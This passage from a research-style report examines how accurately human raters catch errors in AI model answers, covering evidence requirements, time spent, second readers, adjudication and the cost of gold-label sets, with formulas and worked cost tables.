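People who had to supply the right value flagged fewer claims, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent, Beck and colleagues again found less flagging and fewer false alarms, but no difference in accuracy. So the requirement mostly made people less willing to flag claims (a criterion shift).

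The shift was small, but raters had little extra work to do, since the right value was usually in the table on the screen and took only a few seconds to enter. Correcting a model's answer can take minutes, because the rater may have to find out who founded a company or what a court decided. Raters who had to make such corrections would have a much stronger reason to let doubtful claims pass.

Overall accuracy can hide such a shift when errors are rare. If a one-sided requirement raised the share of errors missed by five percentage points and lowered the false alarm rate by the same amount, accuracy on the seven tables would fall by less than one point. On the earlier 1,000 claims, of which 100 were false, accuracy would rise by four points, even though raters would be finding fewer errors.

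### What else affected the emissions checkers

The kind of error mattered far more than the requirement did. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, and so belonged to a different year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Asking participants for the right value can't give them knowledge they lack, but it lets a reviewer see what they misunderstood.

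The false alarm rate depended heavily on one table from a BlackBerry report. The claim about it was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right. If the four errors included one of each kind the researchers describe, this table accounted for about four-fifths of all false alarms. The fall in false alarms among participants who had to supply a value may therefore have come mostly from this one item.

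The bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help. It was £0.75, or an average of 7.5 pence per person, compared with £1.95 in basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best. Some had sent messages saying they enjoyed the work, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers expected.

Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04), and people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong. But in the regression, which divided people into four groups by time spent, slower people were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. A few people who left the page open while doing something else could hide this pattern in a simple correlation but would have little effect on a comparison of four groups. The regression also adjusted for age and other differences,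 which may also have helped reveal the pattern. The slower people may simply have been more careful.

People's attitude to AI predicted their results better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more negative view missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. Whether the first three claims were all correct or all wrong made no difference. The participants seem to have kept the level of trust they started with instead of adjusting it to what they saw, at least over ten tables.

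### Correcting whole answers

Results were more favourable in a study of real model answers. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 answers in Chinese, 15 each, by editing the text until it was accurate. They looked things up using either Google or GPT-4o. Other people had already highlighted the errors in the same answers without correcting them. The researchers report that the editors identified more errors than the highlighters did and agreed with one another more often.

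The participants spent about 61 minutes editing 15 answers, or four minutes each. Using Google rather than GPT-4o made no significant difference to their speed or to how much they deleted.

This isn't a fair test of correction against highlighting, because the two groups also differed in who they were and how they searched, with the earlier group having only Wikipedia. The researchers also counted every deleted word as an error that the editor had identified, which can overstate the number of errors found. In one of their examples, a model wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as a director's first film, then correctly said that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The editor replaced the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true but no longer fitted the answer.

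The contrast with the emissions experiment still makes sense. The earlier project had selected answers that seemed to contain errors, and the editors' instructions described the whole job as finding and correcting them. Editors could still have saved time by leaving an answer unchanged, but that would have looked like unfinished work. The emissions checkers had a button marked "correct", and choosing it looked like a valid answer.

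### Explanations that don't explain

Free-text reasons have a weaker record than copied passages. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study in which asking people to justify their answers didn't make them more accurate. In a sentence-classification study they also cite, accuracy improved when people gave reasons and then saw an opposing argument, but collecting more labels worked better on a fixed budget.

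Requiring raters to explain their verdicts can produce a lot of useless text. In a relabelling project reported in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether 400 short texts were consistent with a source passage. The source was on the screen, so workers didn't have to search. They had to explain each verdict briefly, whichever way they judged, and the researchers read every explanation. The researchers rejected 1,163 submissions and approved 1,200, a rejection rate of 49.2%. Many of the rejected submissions had no meaningful explanation. Others repeated the same text for different items, copied the source or the statement, or gave a reason that contradicted the verdict.

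Workers spent an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds on each submission and 3 minutes on the approved ones, so the rejected ones must have averaged about 1 minute 40 seconds. The researchers sent rejected items back to be redone and needed about five rounds to get three approved labels for each text. They paid $572 in total, including two small pilots, or about $0.48 per approved label, not counting their own reviewing time.

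The explanations exposed careless work, but the approved labels were still poor. Agreement among workers was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07. Their majority verdict was that about 76% of the texts were consistent, far more than in the original labels. Even among texts that all three workers marked as consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the researchers' corrected label. A rater can sensibly explain why a text seems fine without noticing the one detail that is wrong.

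Nahum and colleagues deliberately used ordinary workers with little screening and no special training, so a company with trained raters should get better explanations. But their results suggest that a company that rejects bad explanations still needs to measure how many errors the remaining raters miss.

### Using justifications to settle disputes

Justifications may be more useful to the next person who checks the item. In a third version of the web-page task, Kutlu and colleagues had one worker submit a rating and a passage, then showed both to four reviewers, who could confirm or change the rating. The reviewers fixed 82% of the errors and introduced none, raising the share of correct ratings from 78% to 96%.

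That result appears to need all four reviewers, because accuracy with only one was 85%. Five workers who each judged the page independently and copied a passage reached 92%, so showing reviewers someone else's passage added about four points for the same number of judgments. Reviewing saved hardly any time, with experienced reviewers taking 26 seconds per page compared with 27 for judging from scratch, though reviewers also had to explain in their own words why they agreed or disagreed. The saving could be larger on a fact-checking task, because the first rater would already have done the search.

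Reviewers could also catch simple slips. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs for adoption, but copied a passage from it listing dogs that needed a home. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and corrected the rating. Without the passage, the slip would have looked like any other disagreement.

Live discussion can settle more disputes than reading a written reason, but it takes much more time. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, gave workers difficult sentences and asked whether each one showed that a person had lived in a particular place. In one version, workers who disagreed saw each other's written reasons and argued by instant message. In the other, they read a single opposing reason and could change their answer. Discussion raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and reading one reason raised it by 6.8. A discussion took an average of 225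 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a reason and reconsidering.

Before starting, workers in Chen and colleagues' study had to pass a quiz on the rules, and they practised telling good reasons from bad ones. The rules had short names that workers could cite in an argument. Fact-checking disputes are often easier to settle than the disputes in that study, since a good source may immediately end an argument about a date. Disputes over whether a claim is misleading would be more like those in the study.

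None of this helps when every rater misses the same error, because then there is no dispute to settle. In many cases in the relabelling project, three workers agreed on the wrong verdict and each wrote an acceptable explanation. The project's two expert annotators, both authors of the paper, had more success when they compared their own verdicts. They worked separately, then discussed the texts on which they disagreed. Of the resulting changes, 69% were from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had found a problem that the other had overlooked. It therefore seems sensible to send an item to adjudication whenever one careful rater flags it and gives a reason, instead of letting the majority decide.

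### Justifications written by AI

Some raters already use AI models against the rules, and they can paste in a claim, pick a verdict and get a fluent explanation within seconds. The most common grounds for rejection in the relabelling project, such as repeated or empty text, wouldn't catch these explanations. Reviewers might prefer them to the short, clumsy ones that honest raters write in a hurry.

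Nahum and colleagues tried to prevent this by disabling right-clicks and the keyboard shortcut for copying. A rater can get around that with a phone or by retyping the text. Blocking copying would also hinder honest fact-checkers, who need to copy claims into a search engine.

Passages and links are somewhat safer because software can check that a quoted sentence appears on the linked page. This is one reason Kutlu and colleagues chose copied passages over free text. The check catches invented quotations, but a model with web search can find a real page and quote a real sentence from it. That evidence may be good, and a reviewer can still use it, but it no longer shows that the rater read anything.

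That matters most for gold labels, which could then share the model's mistakes. A record of the rater's searches and time spent on each page would be better evidence that a person did the check. The task built by Soprano and colleagues could support such a record, since workers had to use its built-in search engine to get an acceptable link. Raters could still fake a search, but that takes time, and they have less reason to skip reading a page they have to open anyway.

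### Asking for evidence for both verdicts

If raters have to give evidence only for "wrong", the obvious remedy is to require it for "correct" too. Kutlu and colleagues did the equivalent for relevance judgments, asking workers for a passage whichever verdict they gave. They had considered asking for one only when a worker judged a page relevant, but worried that this would push people towards "not relevant" because it would take less effort.

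The same rule can still require more work for some verdicts than for others. One good passage can prove that a page is relevant, but no single passage can prove that a whole page is irrelevant. Some workers dealt with this by entering "N/A" or saying that the text hadn't helped. Fact-checkers face a similar problem with claims that a model has made up. They can quote a source that gives a different date for the Nobel Prize, but if a model invents a scientific paper, there may be no source they can quote to show that the paper doesn't exist.

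Raters therefore need a third option for claims they can't confirm, with its own required evidence, such as a list of the searches they tried. Kutlu and colleagues describe a later project that gave judges a list of standard reasons for rejecting a page and space to write their own. For fact-checking, the reasons could include "no source mentions this" and "sources disagree". The company would have to check some of these verdicts too, or raters would start choosing "couldn't confirm" to save effort.

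Requiring evidence for every verdict takes much longer than requiring it only for flags, because most claims are true. If evidence takes two minutes per claim, a rater who flags 105 of 1,000 claims spends three and a half hours justifying the flags, but would spend more than 33 hours justifying every verdict. Beck and colleagues suggest a less time-consuming way to equalise the burden, in which one group only judges the items and another corrects those that the first group flags. The first group then has no extra work when it flags an item, but it also doesn't have to look anything up, so this would do little to stop raters from passing claims without checking them.

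A company could also reverse the usual rule and ask for evidence only when a rater marks a claim as correct. Flagging a claim would then take less effort than passing it, so raters would probably raise more false alarms. But if the company sends every flag to adjudication anyway, that review could remove most of them, whereas nobody would normally recheck an error that a rater had passed. Having to find evidence would also help raters catch errors before passing them. For example, a rater who has to quote a source for the year 1910 is likely to notice that every source gives 1911.

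## Where extra time stops helping

Paying raters for accuracy and requiring evidence both work largely by getting them to check for longer. Extra time eventually stops helping, because raters run out of things they know how to check or find sources they can't interpret. A simple formula can estimate when this happens and how much another minute helps.

### A curve that levels off

Suppose a rater could eventually catch a share m of the errors in an item and would never catch the rest, however long the work took. Suppose also that each minute turns up the same fraction of the catchable errors still left. The detection rate after t minutes is then

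detection rate = m(1 − e^(−t/T))

T is the number of minutes a rater takes to find about 63% of the errors they could ever find. With m = 0.8 and T = 3, the detection rate is 51% at 3 minutes, 69% at 6, 79% at 12 and 80% at 24. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have fitted such a curve to people checking model answers.

Psychologists have long used a curve of this shape for quick judgments. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* attributes it to Wickelgren and describes a common way of measuring it, in which people must answer as soon as they hear a tone. The psychologists' version tracks d' instead of the detection rate, so people can't raise their score just by flagging more. It also includes an initial delay, during which accuracy stays at chance. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* applies the curve to judgments of Mandarin sentences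 and treats the delay, the pace of improvement and the final level of accuracy as separate quantities. A fact-checker's delay would include the time it takes to read the answer.

The curve might have a different shape in fact-checking. A rater who checks ten claims in order, at a minute each, finds errors at a constant rate for ten minutes and then finds no more. If the rater starts with the most doubtful claims, the gains start to shrink sooner, because later checks are less likely to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports this pattern for an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs against company accounts. With a single look-up, the reviewer caught a third of the planted errors and picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would. Further look-ups helped less and less. People may be worse at choosing what to check, but the readers who thought aloud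 over long answers also turned to suspicious details first.

The time a rater needs depends heavily on what counts as an item. In a second experiment by Mei and colleagues, 18 regular users of language models were allowed five checks on each long answer. With only a simple confidence label on each sentence, they took about 3.5 minutes per check, including recording a verdict and a reason, and 62.5% of their verdicts were right. With more detailed guidance on what to check, they took about 2.7 minutes and 72.5% were right, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A T of three minutes is therefore plausible for one claim but much too short for a long answer, on which these people spent 22 to 29 minutes without checking everything.

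Studies of medical imaging give some support for the levelling-off, though the task is very different from checking facts. In chest X-ray studies summarised in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, after the first ten seconds readers covered more of the image than a random scanning program did, but the extra coverage did not significantly affect how many nodules they found. In *Relationship between observation time and detection rate of focal lesions in Esophagogastroduodenoscopy*, the odds of finding a lesion in the upper digestive tract rose with observation time up to 15 to 20 minutes and were no higher beyond that. Those odds come from hospital records, and a doctor who finds a lesion probably stays longer to photograph it and take a sample, so the records may exaggerate how much time helps.

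### When another minute no longer pays

Let p be the average number of errors per item, V the value to the company of catching one, and w the rater's wage per minute. The company's expected gain from t minutes of checking, after wages, is

pVm(1 − e^(−t/T)) − wt

At time t, another minute of checking brings in about (pVm/T)e^(−t/T) and costs w. The company should stop paying for more time when the two are equal, which happens at

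t* = T ln(pVm / (wT))

If there is one error in every five items (p = 0.2), each error caught is worth $50 and the wage is $0.50 a minute, checking initially brings in $2.67 a minute. This falls to $0.50 by five minutes, matching the wage, so t* is about 5 minutes, and the rater catches 65% of the errors. The table shows how these results change when one of the starting values changes.

| Change | Best time per item | Detection rate at that time |
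|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 minutes | 65% |
| An error is worth $100 instead of $50 | 7.1 minutes | 73% |
| One error in ten items instead of one in five | 2.9 minutes | 50% |
| Ceiling of 40% instead of 80% | 2.9 minutes | 25% |
| Checking takes twice as long (T = 6) | 5.9 minutes | 50% |

Doubling the cost of an error adds only two minutes to the optimal checking time, t*, because t* grows with the logarithm of that cost. A company with only a rough idea of what an error costs can therefore still choose a sensible time budget, unless errors cost very little. At $10 per error, t* is about 12 seconds, and below about $9.40, checking isn't worth the rater's wage.

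A low ceiling on the share of errors raters can catch shortens the best time budget. If the ceiling is 40%, the company does better to cut raters' time and spend the money on better sources, training or different raters. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If longer checking produces more of them, as it seemed to among the slower people in the emissions experiment, the best time is shorter than t*. Raters paid by throughput may stop well before t* anyway.

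### What sets the ceiling

A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge cannot detect some errors. The emissions checkers caught 31% of errors about reporting rules, compared with 82% of apparent typing slips. Since an item can contain both kinds, m depends on the rater and the mix of errors.

More time also won't help a rater whose search never reaches the relevant passage, or who finds it behind a paywall. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes people answering questions from large collections of documents. They sometimes overlooked a "not" or confused the person who signed a document with the person who approved it, but these mistakes almost disappeared when they were looking at the right part of the document.

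A persuasive answer may also limit how much extra time helps. If an invented quotation convinces a rater that a claim needs no further checking, as may have happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, having half an hour left won't help.

Fatigue can reduce the effort raters put into the time they have. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* found that people reading medical images spent less time on each case as a session went on, with reductions of 9% to 23% in four studies. Practice could explain some of that speed-up. Forcing people to continue may not restore their attention. According to the research review in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), making people search longer for rare targets in difficult images didn't reduce the number they missed.

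### Estimating the curve from a pilot

A company can estimate m and T by planting errors in some answers and randomly assigning raters to three or four time limits. If m is 0.8 and T is 3 minutes, raters with 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes should catch about 39%, 59%, 74% and 80% of the planted errors. The catch rate at the longest limit is close to m, and the rates at the shorter limits show how quickly raters approach it.

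The long limit is essential. In principle, two limits are enough if one is twice the other. Writing D₁ for the detection rate at the shorter limit and D₂ for the rate at the longer one, the ceiling is

m = D₁² / (2D₁ − D₂)

With 51% at 3 minutes and 69% at 6, this gives a ceiling of 80%, apart from rounding. If chance shifts the results to 53% and 66%, the estimate falls to 70%, and if it shifts them to 48% and 72%, the estimate rises to 96%. Shifts of three percentage points are common even with 350 planted errors at each time limit. Testing at 16 minutes with the same number of errors would measure the ceiling to within about four points either way.

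Random assignment is just as important. In the document study, people got 86% of questions right when they answered in under a minute, but only 68% when they took more than ten, probably because the harder questions took longer. Raters in the pilot will often finish before their limit, so the company should plot each group's average time against its results, without re-sorting raters by how long they took. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* gives an example from a visual task. The researchers set six time limits, with 60 trials at each, and fitted a curve to the average response time and accuracy for each limit.

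Results from a single time limit can't show whether raters missed errors because they needed more time or because they couldn't have found them at all. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct ratings. The experts may have found all the errors they could, or they might have caught, say, 80% if they had kept going. The same uncertainty applies to a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

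Showing raters the same item twice offers another way to separate the two. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked people to find a letter T among many Ls, and showed each picture twice at different points in the session. If a person misses targets purely by chance, the share missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. If some targets are impossible for that person to find, the share will be higher. With P₁ and P₂ for the two miss rates and P₁₂ for the share missed both times, the share that the person can never find is

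(P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

The illustrative rater misses 49% of errors in three minutes. If the rater checks the same answers twice and 31% of the errors are missed both times, the formula puts the share that is impossible to find at about 20%, which matches a ceiling of 80%. In the letter task, the impossible share was indistinguishable from zero. Fact-checkers would remember a repeated answer much better than a picture of scattered letters and might repeat their first verdict, which would make the ceiling look too low. A gap of several weeks between checks might reduce this problem.

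Planted errors can also change how raters work. Chen and Howe's participants searched for a target that appeared in 4% of the images. When the researchers raised that share to 44% by adding images that always contained a target, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had none, compared with 13.5. Using planted images instead of a second reader raised both correct detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with a target from those without. A pilot full of errors may therefore overstate the share of errors that raters catch when errors are rare.

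The kind of planted error also matters. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planted targets helped people notice rare ones without increasing false alarms, but mainly when the planted and rare targets looked alike. If a company plants only wrong dates, raters will probably learn to check dates, and their detection rate will be a poor measure of how well they catch invented sources or missing warnings. The planted errors should resemble the errors the model makes, and the pilot should keep them reasonably rare.

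### One rater for six minutes or two for three

Six minutes of wages can buy one 6-minute check or two 3-minute checks by different raters. Suppose the company flags whatever either rater flags. If both raters have the same blind spots but notice other errors independently, the two short checks catch 69% of errors, the same as the long one. If their misses are completely independent, so that each may know what the other doesn't, the two short checks catch 76%.

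| Total paid time | One rater | Two raters, same blind spots | Two raters, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 69% | 76% |
| 12 minutes | 79% | 79% | 90% |
| 24 minutes | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 minutes, including 1 minute of reading per rater | 65% | 59% | 63% |

Adding a second rater who misses different errors becomes more advantageous as the first rater approaches the limit of what they can find. But the second rater must also read the answer before finding any errors, which matters more when the time budget is short. If reading takes each rater a minute, one rater with six minutes does better than two with three minutes each, even when the two miss errors independently.

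Flagging every claim that either rater flags also adds false alarms. If each rater independently flags 5% of true claims, together they flag nearly 10%. In the earlier set of 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, they would raise about 88 false alarms, compared with 45 for one rater. One rater with more time may avoid most of this increase.

In studies of repeated checking, the overlap between two people's misses varies enormously. One of the most favourable results comes from screening abstracts for literature reviews. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which a single reviewer missed about 13% of the relevant studies and two reviewers missed about 3%. If their misses had been independent, two reviewers would have missed about 2%. A single reviewer takes about 60% less time than two, so adding a second more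 than doubles the labour, but it eliminates about four-fifths of the misses.

A second reader helps much less in breast cancer screening. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed up 106,093 screening mammograms in the Netherlands. One radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers, and two caught 68.8% when a flag from either was enough. If their misses had been independent, two would have caught about 87%. The second radiologist found 38 more cancers and added about 120 false alarms.

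The formula for m, applied to one reader and two, gives a ceiling of about 99% for abstracts and 69% for mammograms. The mammogram figure depends on more than skill. Some of the cancers diagnosed later had probably not appeared when the women were screened. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, which may have made their misses more alike, though the radiologists tried not to look at it before deciding. Still, the contrast makes sense for fact-checking. A wrong date in a well-documented biography is more like a relevant abstract, since anyone who looks carefully has what they need to find it. A subtle error in a medical answer may be more like a faint shadow on a mammogram.

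When the two radiologists discussed their disagreements instead of referring every woman whom either had flagged, they avoided 24 of the roughly 120 extra false alarms and missed only one of the 38 extra cancers. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a similar ratio of false alarms to extra cancers in another programme. Double reading there led to 44 more recalls among 28,636 women and found 11 more cancers, which is three false alarms for each extra cancer.

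Adding people with different training helped find more cancers. Duijm and colleagues also had two radiographers, who normally take the images, read every mammogram together. One radiologist plus this pair caught 75.2% of cancers, compared with 68.8% for two radiologists. But the pair added nearly eight false alarms for every extra cancer, so some of their advantage came from flagging mammograms more readily.

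Raters on the same project may also develop the same blind spots because they see the same work. When errors are rare, people become more inclined to answer "no error". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that this can lead raters to miss the same errors, so a majority vote repeats the mistake instead of cancelling it. A company could reduce these shared misses by choosing raters with different expertise or requiring the second rater to search a different source.

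### A second pass over translations

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a machine translation study by Google researchers, compares reviewing one's own annotations with reviewing someone else's. Professional translators marked the errors in machine-translated news articles, using a standard scheme that records each error's location, type and severity. A translator then reviewed a finished set of marks and could delete, change or add to them. Sometimes the marks were the translator's own and sometimes another person's, but the translators weren't told which.

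| Change, as a share of the original marks | Own marks | Another person's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, Chinese to English | 11% | 25% |
| Deleted, English to German | 10% | 21% |
| Added, Chinese to English | 30% | 59% |
| Added, English to German | 41% | 55% |

Translators marked many additional errors even when rechecking their own work. If every addition was correct and the second pass took as long as the first, the levelling-off formula implies that the first pass had found only 60 to 70% of the errors the same translator could eventually find. More time would therefore have helped, at least in a second sitting. Another person rechecking the work added more errors than the original translator did, which suggests that translators also differ in which errors they miss or in what they count as an error.

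Riley and colleagues had no independent list of true errors, so they tested quality by checking whether the revised marks agreed better with those of translators who had worked separately. Agreement rose after both kinds of second pass, and on average it rose more when a different person did the review. For Chinese to English, the overlap between two people's marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 after one pass each. It was 0.36 between marks that one translator had made and reviewed alone and marks that a second had made and a third had reviewed. The extra marks probably weren't mostly false alarms, because separate groups would have had little reason to invent the same ones, though agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

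A reviewer who sees the first rater's marks may accept false ones. When the researchers inserted false marks on randomly chosen words that no translator had objected to, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. A company could plant false marks in the same way to find reviewers who approve whatever they see.

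These translators had both texts on the screen and years of practice, so they missed errors mostly through lapses in attention or judgment. Fact-checkers also miss errors because they don't search, and rereading the answer won't fix that. A second pass doesn't guarantee correct labels either. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), researchers used a language model's output to re-examine 100 labels describing how published datasets were made, and judged 26 wrong even though human quality checkers had approved them.

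### Second opinions on medical answers

The closest evidence on model factuality comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 from a model they told to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they knew.

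These first-pass raters hardly agreed on where the errors were. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure read like kappa, was about 0.15. Two raters gave the same verdict on most sections, but nearly always because both had found no error. Among the 1,741 sections with claims and more than one rater, the raters unanimously found an error in only six.

Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudication, mostly because the raters had disagreed with one another or with an automatic judge built on GPT-5. Medical experts found errors in 692 of them. Fact-checkers hired through the online platform Prolific, who had passed its skills test, found errors in 596. In most of these sections, at least one first-pass rater had seen no error. Since the researchers chose the sections for suspected errors, the results don't give a general miss rate.

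Individual raters can be roughly compared against labels that combined unanimous first-pass verdicts with the adjudicators' decisions. By that measure, a single rater caught about a fifth of the sections with errors. The AI researchers caught 37%, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%, using the medical experts' decisions. The requirement to find a source may partly explain this order, but the groups judged different sections, which weren't assigned at random.

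A second rater helped a lot at this low level. The agreement figures imply that one rater flagged about 8% of sections and at least one of two raters flagged about 14%, so the second added nearly as many flags as the first. However, the fact-checkers rejected about a quarter of first-pass flags. Even five raters who each caught 21% of errors, and whose misses were completely independent, would together catch only 69%.

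The adjudicators' verdicts should also be treated with some caution. The adjudicators knew from their instructions that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, which probably made them more suspicious. The medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the reviewers' comments, and in another 20% afterwards, when they were asked to assume that the comments were correct. Some errors were also outside the first-pass raters' job. For example, the medical adjudicators could count a non-existent publication as a minor error, but the first-pass raters didn't have to check references.

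Adjudicators also disagreed often. Two medical experts judging the same section reached different verdicts 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 33% of the time. Fact-checkers may have disagreed more partly because they more often needed more evidence. They said they couldn't judge without research in 35% of cases, compared with 12% for medical experts.

The extra review greatly increased the share of the automatic judge's flags that counted as correct. That share was about 2% when measured against only the labels on which all first-pass raters agreed, and 90% when measured against the adjudicated labels. The 90% figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because its output had been used to help choose which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs that were not used to choose sections, 79 to 83% of the same model's flags matched the adjudicated labels, and it still found far more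 errors than a single first-pass rater.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a collection of medical chatbot answers that other researchers had labelled. The automatic judge flagged 65 sections in their sample that counted as correct under the original labels, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them. The experts used a broader definition of an error than MedExpert's raters had, so some of the 51 were not errors under the original definition.

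The study doesn't report how long raters spent on each section, so it can't show how many more errors they would have found with extra time. But lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of the misses. Medical experts did worst on the first pass, yet in adjudication other medical experts recognised errors in most of the suspect sections without doing any research. The adjudicators saw one short section at a time and expected to find a problem, while first-pass raters worked through whole answers that averaged eight sections. Having a second rater check the suspect sections may therefore catch more errors than giving the first rater longer with the whole answer. The company would need to mix in some unflagged sections to measure how many false alarms result from expecting a problem.

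## What added time costs a set of gold labels

A team building a set of gold labels usually has a fixed budget, so every extra minute spent on one item leaves less money for the others. The stopping time t*, which balances a rater's wages against the value of catching one more error, doesn't account for this limit. Whether many quick labels are better than a few careful ones depends on how the team will use them and whether the raters make the same mistakes as the automatic judges.

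### How many items $10,000 buys

Suppose three raters check each item and each earns $30 an hour. If each rater spends three minutes on an item, the item costs $4.50, so $10,000 buys about 2,220 items. At ten minutes per rater, an item costs $15, and the same budget buys about 670. At 30 minutes, an item costs $45, and the budget buys about 220.

Actual pay varies widely around $30. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count of advertised pay, covered 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The median for work in English ranged from $12 on the lowest-paying platform to $160 on the highest, and the median for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 to $180. The count covers many kinds of AI training work besides fact-checking, and the advertisements don't show what the platforms charge their customers. Workers in the union's 2025 survey had a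 median wage of $15.

| Hourly pay | Items at 3 minutes | Items at 10 minutes | Items at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4,440 | 1,330 | 440 |
| $30 | 2,220 | 670 | 220 |
| $180 | 370 | 110 | 37 |

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a labeling project that closely matches the three-minute case. Three people working for a Japanese annotation company each judged the same 1,952 claims from model answers. For every claim, they read the question and the full answer, looked through up to ten candidate web pages, and recorded a verdict, an importance rating, a link and a quoted passage. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per verdict, and would cost $8,820 at $30 an hour.

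Harder claims take much longer. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had PhD students check claims from long AI-written research reports on their own specialties. Labelling 944 claims took more than 400 hours, including work by the researchers' own annotators, or an average of at least 25 minutes per claim. At the students' average pay of about $30 an hour, the whole set would cost more than $12,000. By contrast, people checking a sample of claims for *MUCH* (2025) got through about 350 an hour, or one every ten seconds, which leaves no time for a web search.

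### Costs beyond the first verdict

The cost of a gold set includes pay for labels the team later discards. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers paid all of them but kept only some of their work, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100, more than the crowdworkers before discards but less per usable label. The task was grammar, not fact-checking, but any team that pays for work it later discards faces the same added cost.

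The next table adds four plausible extras to the cost of three verdicts at $30 an hour. It assumes the team discards a quarter of the verdicts it pays for, one item in ten is a hidden test with a known answer, and bonuses average $1.20 per verdict, as in the earlier batch-bonus example. It also assumes an expert paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing one item in five.

| Cost per item | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
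|---|---|---|---|
| Three usable verdicts | $4.50 | $15.00 | $45.00 |
| Discarded verdicts | $1.50 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Hidden test items | $0.67 | $2.22 | $6.67 |
| Bonuses | $3.60 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Expert review | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $13.27 | $28.82 | $73.27 |
| Items for $10,000 | 750 | 350 | 140 |

The extras cut the three-minute set by two-thirds but the 30-minute set by less than two-fifths, because bonuses and reviews cost the same however long the first check took. Quick checking therefore saves less than it appears to when only wages are counted. These figures include searching if the raters do it themselves. If software collects the pages beforehand, the raters need fewer minutes, but the team must pay for the software and rely on the pages it finds.

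### Ranking two judges with imperfect labels

Teams often use gold labels to find out which of two automatic judges is better. Suppose one judge is right about 90% of claims and the other about 85%, and every verdict is simply "correct" or "incorrect". If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, a judge with accuracy a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the judge's errors, this happens with probability

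a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The observed gap between the two judges' results is 5(1 − 2e) percentage points, so wrong labels shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate falls from 15% to 5% and then to 2% as raters get more time. The last column shows the observed gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap. In this calculation, each judge has its own $10,000 set, with no extras.

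| Time per rater | Items | Label errors | Observed accuracies | Observed gap | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2,220 | 15% | 78.0%, 74.5% | 3.5 points | 2.7 |
| 10 minutes | 670 | 5% | 86.0%, 81.5% | 4.5 points | 2.2 |
| 30 minutes | 220 | 2% | 88.4%, 83.6% | 4.8 points | 1.5 |

The careful labels give a gap close to the true five points, but there are so few of them that chance can easily hide it. The better judge would score higher about 99.7% of the time with the quick labels and 93% of the time with the slowest. Most teams would test both judges on the same items. If the judges' errors are independent, this gives ratios of about 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the order is the same.

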